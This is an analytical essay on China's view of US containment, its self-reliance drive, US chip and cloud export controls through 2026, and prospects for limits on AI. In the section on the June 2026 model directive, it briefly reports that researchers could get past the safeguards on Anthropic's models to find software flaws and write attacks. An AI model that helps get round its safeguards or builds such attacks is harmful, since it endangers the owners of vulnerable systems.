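# China's view of US containment, its drive for technological self-reliance, and its willingness to limit AI

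## What containment and self-reliance mean in Chinese policy

Chinese leaders say the United States is trying to stop China's rise, and they have responded with a long campaign to make key technologies at home. American officials reject the charge, and the Biden administration said it wanted neither to contain China nor to start a new Cold War. According to Yu (2024) in *China ‘under siege’*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Chinese officials dispute that denial by pointing to American efforts to keep a technological lead, narrow China's access to world markets and build a coalition of allies.

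Since 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Chinese firms may buy. During that time, officials and scientists from both countries have also discussed limits on AI itself. Some of these limits would cover military uses, such as weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack. Others would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. If the Chinese government believes the US is trying to contain China, it may see any such proposal as another restriction. It may also have other reasons for refusing, and these are hard to tell apart from its concern about containment.

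### Xi's charge of March 2023

Containment, *ezhi* (遏制) in Chinese, is the charge that the United States aims to stop China's rise. Top leaders long made this charge without naming the United States. Xi Jinping, China's president and the general secretary of its Communist Party, named it on 6 March 2023, in a meeting with business figures who sit on the national political advisory body. He told them that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, and that its development faced severe and unprecedented challenges. The report by the state broadcaster CCTV, *习近平在看望参加政协会议的民建工商联界委员时强调 正确引导民营经济健康发展高质量发展* (2023), gives the three nouns as 遏制, 围堵 and 打压. According to Yu, this was the first time Xi had openly named the United States as the leading force in containing China. *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of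 potential conflict* (2023), from BTPM, a public broadcaster in New York State, covers the press conference that Qin Gang, then foreign minister, held the next day.

The Associated Press report *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’* (McDonald, 2023) ties the accusation to one president. But Xi was describing the five years after the Party congress of October 2017, and Donald Trump was in office for more than three of them. In this account, containment is a settled American policy that continues from one administration to the next, so a friendly gesture from any one of them probably counts for less than it otherwise would.

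Xi went on in the same passage to list troubles at home, including repeated Covid outbreaks and growing downward pressure on the economy, which foreign coverage mostly left out. He was speaking to entrepreneurs whose confidence the Party wanted to restore, and it was convenient to give them someone abroad to blame. An English version printed under the CCTV report omits both the accusation and the domestic troubles. It is much shorter than the Chinese, so the editors may only have been cutting for length, but a reader who knew no Chinese would have thought it was a mild speech about private business.

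### Self-reliance and chokepoint technology

Self-reliance is the policy of developing and making key technologies inside China so that no foreign state can cut them off. Officials in Mao Zedong's era called it *zili gengsheng* (自力更生), roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts". Xi prefers *zili ziqiang* (自立自强), which adds the idea of growing strong. The policy mainly targets chokepoint technologies, which China must import and could be denied, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them. The Chinese expression, *ka bozi* (卡脖子), means to grip someone by the neck. Foreign governments restrict China's access through export controls, which are rules that require a licence to sell, ship or give access to listed goods or technology abroad.

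Chinese officials can point to an earlier period when China made technological advances despite foreign restrictions. In 1960, as its quarrel with Mao widened, the Soviet government withdrew the experts who were helping to build Chinese industry, leaving projects unfinished. The United States had by then embargoed trade with China for a decade, and its allies kept common lists of technology that they would not sell to communist countries. Chinese scientists still tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. "Two bombs, one satellite" has since been official shorthand for what a poor and isolated country can do alone, although Soviet advisers had helped to start the nuclear programme and several of its leading scientists had trained in the West.

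The modern shock came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, because it had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine and replace its leadership. The case showed that one American agency could stop a major Chinese firm by blocking its supply of parts.

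In 2019 China's main science-funding body paid for a study of chokepoint technologies by six lead scholars and dozens of researchers, and some of the country's highest decision-makers read the results, according to a summary in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025). One of the study's papers foreshadowed the Central Commission for Science and Technology, a Party body that Xi's government set up in early 2023. But the same collection traces the pursuit of self-reliance in chips to a 1986 plan, with a revival from 2014. Xi's government was therefore promoting self-reliance before the ZTE case and the chip controls, and Yu also writes that American restrictions intensified a push at least a decade old. If that is right, lifting the controls would weaken one motive for the policy but leave the others in place.

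### The Politburo session of April 2025

By 2023 Xi was presenting self-reliance as an economic strategy as well as a defence. The day before the containment remark, he told delegates from Jiangsu province that China needed high-level self-reliance in science and technology to achieve better growth, according to the official account, *习近平在参加江苏代表团审议时强调 牢牢把握高质量发展这个首要任务* (2023).

Xi applied the idea to AI on 25 April 2025, at a "collective study session" of the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership of about two dozen people. At these sessions, held roughly every six weeks, an outside expert lectures, the members discuss, and Xi speaks. Only one earlier session, in October 2018, had been about AI. The public knows the 2025 speech through an official summary, or readout, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *At the 20th Collective Study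 Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", an admission that China trailed in places, and to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software. The aim was a system of AI hardware and software that would be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "autonomously controllable". Graham Webster, who edited DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' reactions, explains *zizhu* as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Xi also said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He went on to say that AI could be an "international public good", and proposed that China help poorer countries and that work on global rules start early.

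The same short speech includes calls to win superiority in AI, end dependence on foreigners and put safeguards in place. The readout gives no order of priority if these goals conflict.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans turn such speeches into tasks for ministries and provinces. The Party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 2026–2030 plan on 23 October 2025, and the legislature then had to expand it into an outline, according to CSET's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). The legislature approved the outline on 12 March 2026, and it now guides China's industrial, technology, trade and investment policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

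The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, devotes a four-chapter part to "high-level technology self-reliance and self-strengthening". Its headline target is for research and development spending to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, or at least 40% over five years. That minimum is below the 9.1% growth China recorded for 2025. The plan classes the target as "anticipatory", while its targets for grain and energy capacity are "binding". For chips, it lists better advanced manufacturing processes, key equipment and materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory, but gives no figures for them.

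The planners were even more tentative about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. In the Chinese text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), they commit the government to *study* building very large computing clusters (论证建设) and promise state purchases and rental of computing services.

Self-reliance in this plan still allows for recruiting from abroad. A neighbouring passage in the Hubei Daily text promises an immigration system for highly skilled technologists. The authorities also press harder on some kinds of dependence than on others. *China Bulletin* (2026), from the US congressional commission USCC, observes that they have pushed AI companies towards domestic hardware but have not applied the same pressure to training methods, even though American critics accuse several Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger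 one.

The chapter on China's surroundings is less blunt than Xi was in 2023. It warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" but names no country. It is more frank about the domestic economy, describing sluggish demand and weak consumption alongside strong supply.

### How Chinese thinking hardened

Yu traces a clear shift in the prevailing view in Beijing, from biding time in a low-intensity rivalry to preparing for "protracted competition". The evidence comes from speeches, state-media editorials, scholars' publications and private conversations with strategists. In 2019 Xi was confident that world power was shifting towards China. In December 2020 He Yiting, a close adviser on ideology, warned leaders in the Party's newspaper that attitudes abroad had changed drastically. Some in Beijing had hoped that Joe Biden would soften Trump's policy, but he pursued a similar one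 with more allies and better coordination. At the Party congress of October 2022 Xi abandoned the slogan of a "new type of great power relations", which had stood for avoiding conflict, and officials quietly stopped describing trade as the stabiliser of the relationship.

Yu attributes the rivalry both to American containment and to China's own economic downturn, and argues that domestic politics, long-term prosperity and national survival shape China's US policy more than anything the Americans do. The downturn sometimes leads Chinese leaders to calm relations, because they need the growth, and at other times to sharpen their rhetoric so that Washington takes the blame. Yu's evidence cannot show how much of the hardening each cause produced, but it is enough to establish that not every complaint about containment can be taken as a plain statement of what Chinese leaders fear.

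Chinese strategists also disagree about the contest with the United States. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of the best-known, argues that American decline is only relative and may not go as China expects, which is a reason for caution. Analysts at a think tank tied to the security services think the United States is declining more steadily and that the two countries have room to coexist. Zhang Weiwei of Fudan University, who has lectured the Politburo and has millions of followers online, expects China to win outright. Yu finds it hard to say which camp is prevailing and thinks current policy draws on all of them.

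The disagreement extends to self-reliance. Li Wei, who heads a centre for American studies at Renmin University, compares the technology contest to the US–Soviet arms race and warns that a country cannot innovate in economic isolation or by state direction alone. Li wants foreign talent and market investment to keep flowing.

### Who speaks for Beijing, and what their words prove

Xi's speeches carry the most authority, especially since he moved foreign policy from the ministries to the top Party bodies, but few address this subject. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the April 2025 readout one of "precious few utterances" on AI from Xi directly. However, readouts are edited, and their editors decide what foreigners and citizens see. When China and another government each publish a readout of the same meeting, points that appear in both are more reliable than those that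 appear in only one.

Plans and regulations are better evidence of what the state will do, because officials' budgets and careers depend on them, but they are poor evidence of motive. Foreign and defence ministry statements reliably show the position the government currently presents to foreign audiences, which it can change without embarrassment.

Among state media, the *People's Daily* runs commentaries on the United States and Taiwan under the pen name Zhong Sheng ("voice of China"). Yu finds such editorials blunter and more confrontational than official statements. They show what the Party wants readers to feel, which may differ from what its negotiators will accept.

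Scholars' views are the hardest to weigh as evidence of official thinking. Some scholars, such as Wang Jisi and Jia Qingguo of Peking University, have advised the leadership, as have retired ambassadors, and former officers have connections to the military. They can talk to foreigners more freely than officials can, within limits that have tightened under Xi. A professor's support for an AI treaty is evidence that the idea is permissible in Beijing, but only weak evidence that anyone in power agrees with it.

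A government that sincerely worries about AI and one that only wants a good name abroad would make the same statements. Sacrifices are better evidence, such as letting in inspectors, forgoing chips that companies want to buy, or holding back a product that would have sold, because a government makes them only for something it badly wants. They still don't show what it wants, since one act can serve several purposes. Some speeches are also stronger evidence than others. In the DigiChina collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out that Xi uses study sessions to signal preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Once thousands of officials have acted on such a signal, it is hard to reverse.

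### Four explanations for refusing limits

When Chinese officials turn down a limit on AI, four explanations compete.

The *containment explanation* is that Chinese officials see the limit as another form of American containment. Xi's 2023 charge supports this, as does Yu's judgement that Beijing will concede nothing to what it perceives as containment. Triolo adds that Chinese leaders increasingly suspect the United States of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to gain a decisive advantage over China. Leaders who suspect this would see an American proposal for restraint as a trick. If this explanation is right, the sponsor of a limit matters as much as its content, and we should expect Chinese officials to reject terms from Washington that they would accept from the United Nations or propose themselves.

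On the *catch-up explanation*, China's leaders refuse a ceiling on AI capability because China is behind and a ceiling would keep it there. The Politburo's talk of disparities fits this explanation, as does a June 2024 speech, quoted in *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025), in which Xi conceded weakness in "original innovation capabilities" and blamed foreign control of technologies and a shortage of top scientists. The explanation doesn't require hostility, because a trailing power would dislike a freeze even if it completely trusted the leading one. Such a power should still agree to limits where it has already caught up, limits that bind only the leading power, and rules on how people use AI that don't restrict capability.

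The *doubt explanation* is that Chinese leaders do not believe in extreme risks, such as AI escaping human control, and so see little to gain from limiting AI. Helen Toner of CSET notes in the DigiChina collection that the 2025 readout does not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, and that the Politburo's lecturer was an older-style computer vision researcher. Others in the collection lean the other way. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the "unprecedented risks" line Xi's most direct acknowledgement of safety concerns up to then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, agree that the word "unprecedented" is new, but point out that Xi named no particular risk and that leaders had asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI as early as 2018. If the doubt explanation is right, domestic regulators should police political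 content and fraud but ignore the risk of losing control of AI, and no change in American policy would make Chinese leaders more willing to limit it.

The last explanation, the *bargaining explanation*, is that Beijing withholds agreement on AI until it gets concessions elsewhere, perhaps on tariffs, chips or Taiwan. Chinese texts offer little support for this, as one would expect, since negotiators do not announce such tactics. Yu does describe a strategy of limiting the damage from Washington while gaining time to develop China's own technology, and a belief in Beijing that Trump will make deals outside the usual political bounds. If this explanation is right, talks should start and stop depending on disputes unrelated to AI, and produce loose promises that are easy to suspend.

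The explanations come apart most clearly over what would change Beijing's mind.

| Explanation | If Washington lifted its chip controls | If Chinese AI drew level | If evidence of extreme risk mounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Resistance falls | Little change while other restrictions stay | Little change if Washington is the sponsor |
| Catch-up | Resistance lasts until the gap closes | Resistance falls | Support for limits on the leader only |
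| Doubt | No change | No change | Resistance falls, and rules at home tighten |
| Bargaining | Officials take the concession and name another price | The price goes up | The price goes up |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and the mix may differ between the army, which has weapons to protect, and a ministry that wants foreign investment. The containment and bargaining explanations are the easiest to confuse, because under both, Chinese officials complain about export controls and ask for relief before they will talk about AI. The two can be told apart by how officials act after they get some relief. An official who feared containment should become easier to negotiate with on the substance of AI limits, while one who was bargaining should make a new demand.

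## US controls on chips, computing and models, 2022–2026

Chinese officials' main evidence that the US is trying to contain China is a series of rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides what goods need an export licence. The first rules, in October 2022, covered AI chips and the machines that make them. By the end of 2026 the rules had been extended to computing time that Chinese firms rent abroad and, for 18 days in June, to any foreigner's use of two AI models. Some details of the rules are hard to explain unless American officials wanted to keep China behind in AI generally, but other details fit poorly with that aim.

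### Chips and chipmaking machines, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring sellers to get a licence before sending China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them. The bureau also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and for Chinese factories capable of making advanced chips (for processors, the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything finer), and it barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. The bureau pointed in the rule to the resources China was putting into modernising its armed forces, and to "military-civil fusion", a policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the army.

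Initially, a chip needed a licence only if it combined great processing power with a fast link to neighbouring chips, so Nvidia, the leading American designer, slowed the link and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau stopped using link speed as a test, so both chips now needed a licence, and added a test of "performance density", or processing power relative to the chip's area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China and blacklisted 13 more organisations, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. From 17 November 2023 exporters needed a licence to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters in China, even for delivery to a subsidiary elsewhere.

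In December 2024, the bureau put 140 more entities, most of them Chinese, on its blacklist, the Entity List, and claimed authority over some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology (Mondaq, *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*).

### The Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the bureau announced a worldwide licensing system. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted 18 allies and partners. Most other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, while the most sensitive, including China, could expect refusal. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) also describes a new kind of control, on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and copying them is enough to obtain the model.

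Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it, arguing that it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. The announcement, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), also warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

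The US then loosened its controls for a while. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences to ship Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began judging each application separately. Sellers had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. Beijing was somewhat reluctant to accept the offer.

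The bureau was tightening controls again by the spring of 2026. On 31 May it told exporters that the 2023 headquarters rule had never lapsed, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. Many exporters had assumed that the rule lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule.

### The model directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the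 letter conveying the order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

Press accounts soon reported that an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

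According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce for the first time treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled good, and use of the model over the internet as an export. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had previously said, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that a foreigner who uses software on a remote server receives no export. Mayer Brown also calls it unprecedented to cite Chinese and Russian military intelligence as grounds for a licence requirement on every foreigner.

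Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the order on Mythos, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions altogether. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the order.

The episode is weak evidence of containment. Anthropic had already closed its services to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, so the order did little to reduce China's access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, stress that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government. The Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export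 Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that officials had singled the company out. Still, a single letter had made two leading models unavailable worldwide in an evening, which gave Chinese officials who remembered the ZTE case another reason to want models of their own.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By then Chinese companies were using an apparently legal way around the chip controls by renting chips instead of buying them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres to serve China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the firms training models in such centres.

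The bureau released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final" rule, which binds companies while the bureau collects comments, in this case until January. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it works.

Under the central test, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". The same test applies to access by companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

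A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit of 12,000,000. TechCrunch put the number at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The number is the same for the H200, which has more memory but no more processing power. Nvidia's newer B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

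DeepSeek, the Hangzhou lab whose cheap models startled American investors in early 2025, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model. It used H800s, which match the H100 in processing power. The same training would take five months on 760 chips, so the threshold leaves room for a modest service or for repeating an efficient training run from 2024, such as V3's. Leading labs now use clusters more than a hundred times as large.

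An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several buildings, because the bureau treats "linked data centres" as one pool, including those that share work only over a network. The wording also refers to Chinese companies in the plural, so two tenants with 400 H100s each would apparently together put an operator over the limit.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba qualifies. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), an operator also needs a licence if a customer with no Chinese owner trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

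The rule applies to chips already in place as well as new shipments. The bureau considers an operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold to have "transferred" its chips, which requires permission. Operators that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The bureau has not defined "significant volume", according to A&O Shearman. Exporters must ask a data centre how it checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

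Another provision covers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk of chips being diverted to China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports monthly, so an American cloud company can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company must still watch how much capacity it rents to Chinese customers.

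The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, but the exception does not cover anything that generates text, images, video or software. The bureau also used the rule to remove the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, from the regulations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies was never legal, because the 2023 rule already covered exports "for" a company headquartered in China. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier bureau guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside export controls, and adds that the bureau had lobbied Congress for a law giving it the power to control such services.

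### Washington's reasons and Beijing's replies

American officials have consistently given military reasons for the controls, and they can name specific recipients. When the Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted 80 entities in March 2025, it accused 27 Chinese entities among them of seeking American goods for military modernisation, including work on hypersonic weapons. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had supplied the National University of Defense Technology, a blacklisted military university that was using an alias. The university develops supercomputers that support China's nuclear weapons programmes, according to the bureau. Cases like this are the best argument for broad controls, because a ban that covers only the army will fail if exporters cannot tell who is really buying.

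The bureau gave a more general reason for the November rule, saying that no one should be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centres in other countries. It also promised to promote American technology for legitimate commercial use.

China's Commerce Ministry has objected to the controls in trade terms. On 4 June 2026, four days after the bureau closed "loopholes" in the chip rules, the ministry's spokesperson, He Yongqian, was asked about such moves. He Yongqian accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" and called on it to end discriminatory measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The statement came eight days before the order on Anthropic's models and was unrelated to it.

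The Commerce Ministry's reply to the November rule went further. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), a spokesperson said on 17 November that the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The Foreign Ministry made the same complaint in October about an American ban on DeepSeek in government offices, but its English version was "overstretching" national security. Both terms are common translations of *fanhua* (泛化), to make something apply too widely. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and China had already used its control of critical minerals as a countermeasure.

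Neither ministry statement, as Global Times printed it, includes the word "containment". In the November statement, the ministry accuses Washington of departing from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and asks for a return to consultation. A government that regards American hostility as permanent might well say this as a formality, but a government that thought its partner had broken a deal would also talk this way. Trump was due in Shenzhen that week for the Asia-Pacific summit. The statements therefore fit the bargaining explanation at least as well as the containment one.

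### Containment or a military precaution?

The strongest evidence for Beijing's view is that the chip controls apply to a company based on where it is headquartered, regardless of what it does. A video game maker in Shenzhen faces the same limit as a missile designer. The US has also responded to one Chinese workaround after another, and in 2023 it extended the controls to weaker chips. Some of the stated reasons are commercial. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security ended a privilege that let a few foreign companies equip their Chinese chip factories without licences, saying that it put American competitors at a disadvantage. The bureau promised licences to keep the existing factories running, but none to expand or upgrade them.

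American officials have also talked about staying ahead. Three weeks before the first chip rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP has argued in a report that without Western equipment, restricted chips, foreign cloud services and stolen model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". The committee does not make the rules, but its argument there is about China's AI industry and has little to do with the military.

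Other features of the controls are evidence against a US plan to hold back China's whole economy. Chinese companies can still import most older chips, which go into cars, appliances and many weapons. The exception for recommender systems covers a large part of what Chinese internet companies do with AI. The two broadest measures of the period, the Diffusion Rule and the Anthropic order, applied to most of the world, not just China.

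The rules on Nvidia's H200 chip are harder to explain as either military policy or containment. Since January 2026 Nvidia has been able to apply to ship H200s to China, where American officials would struggle to check their use. Since November a data centre in Malaysia has needed a licence to rent more than 760 H200s to a Chinese company. Officials consistently focused on military use would worry more about the chips inside China, and officials consistently pursuing containment would not have offered them at all. The most likely explanation is that American officials disagree with each other. The bureau's own announcement describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split inside the government.

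Together, the controls look like an attempt to hold back China's most advanced AI, both civilian and military, because US officials doubt that the two can be separated and many also want American companies to stay ahead. This aim goes beyond military precaution but falls short of stopping China's rise, although Chinese officials who assume the worst can find American statements to support their view.

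The November rule may also complicate future talks on AI limits. An agreement to cap the computing power used for frontier models would need a unit of measurement, a method for adding up linked data centres, and checks on who was using them. American officials have now built all three into a restriction on China, so Chinese negotiators are likely to be wary of the same tools in a draft treaty.

### Effects on Chinese AI

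How much the November rule hurts Chinese firms depends on how much computing they rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The estimate predates the rule, which is meant to prevent that outcome.

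Renting matters so much because China makes few advanced chips. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited the same institute's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, against about 6.9 million for the United States. Huawei's output would be about 1 to 2% of the US total, a gap wide enough that the wish to catch up could explain a Chinese refusal to freeze computing power.

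The companies' own statements support this. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. Alibaba said the next day that it might have to change some plans for data centres abroad and was still assessing the consequences. Executives have some incentive to blame Washington for delays that would have happened anyway, but they also have to answer to shareholders for bad news, so CNA's reports of these calls are better evidence than a ministry's protest. Lau added that in the longer run Chinese firms would have to depend on domestic chips, as the Party has long wanted.

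The controls may also have affected the kind of AI China produces. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. No foreign government can cut off a developer's access to such a model once the developer has downloaded it.

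The study covers four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The researchers counted how often developers "forked" projects (copied them to work on) on the code-sharing site GitHub in the five weeks before and after each event. They compared AI projects with other software, and Chinese developers with American ones. After the events, weekly forks of AI projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers, or one extra fork a week for every seven projects, and by 0.012 among Americans. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted access to advanced computing.

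Jin and colleagues found a similar shift in research. After October 2022, Chinese scientists increased their output of papers, relative to Americans, on getting more out of scarce computing, for example by compressing models or running them on small devices. Researchers in the two countries, including those at American companies, are now about equally likely to use Chinese open models. But American patents almost never mention these models. Jin and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' legal caution about what they disclose.

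The researchers acknowledge that these findings are associations. They could not see where developers lived, so they inferred it from the time of activity, counting anything up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and anything later as American. If those hours are in universal time, which GitHub records, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. Other events also coincided with the US measures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that set off a wave of open development, came out 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 24 days after the controls of December 2024. Either release could have increased the copying of AI code regardless of US policy. China was also promoting open-source software before the chip controls. The controls plausibly strengthened the trend, but this study cannot show by how much.

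If they did, they have made it harder to limit AI by shutting down models after release. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, as Lutnick did in June, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips by training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

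Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents and found that training Chinese models on US models' answers had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples for a large Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a lab pays once for an expensive answer and can then use it in training repeatedly.

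These documented cases of distillation are small, and researchers published several of them openly. They do not establish the secret, organised collection that "industrial-scale" suggests. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the American view is right, chip controls alone cannot keep Chinese models behind, because Chinese labs can make up for some of the computing they lack by training on the output of American models.

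Distillation is awkward for a government committed to self-reliance. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The Chinese government encourages distillation in official documents, though it does not tell companies there to copy American models. In January 2026, eight government agencies included support for distillation in a plan for AI in manufacturing.

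The two governments discussed the matter in Chengdu in July 2026. American officials said that some of the collecting might amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official familiar with the exchange, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no specific commitment. NDTV gives no Chinese account of this part of the talks. If the American account is accurate, Chinese officials did not reject the request simply because it came from Washington, as the containment explanation would suggest. They accepted the principle without defining the difference between theft and normal practice, which required no concession and kept the issue available for later bargaining. Chinese developers seem to expect a definition eventually. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that in recent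 months developers have asked the industry ministry how much use of foreign models still counts as ordinary.

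## China's reluctance to buy the Nvidia chips it is allowed

The Chinese government has also kept American chips out of its market. In July 2025, and again that December, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip it had previously blocked. Both times, Chinese officials held back companies that wanted to buy, even though those companies were short of compute. Beijing's willingness to leave them short is good evidence of its priorities.

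### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, making it just weak enough to comply with the Biden administration's limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. During the trade talks of May and June, Trump's team insisted that the H20 was not up for discussion. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, now described the H20 as "a negotiating chip" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*).

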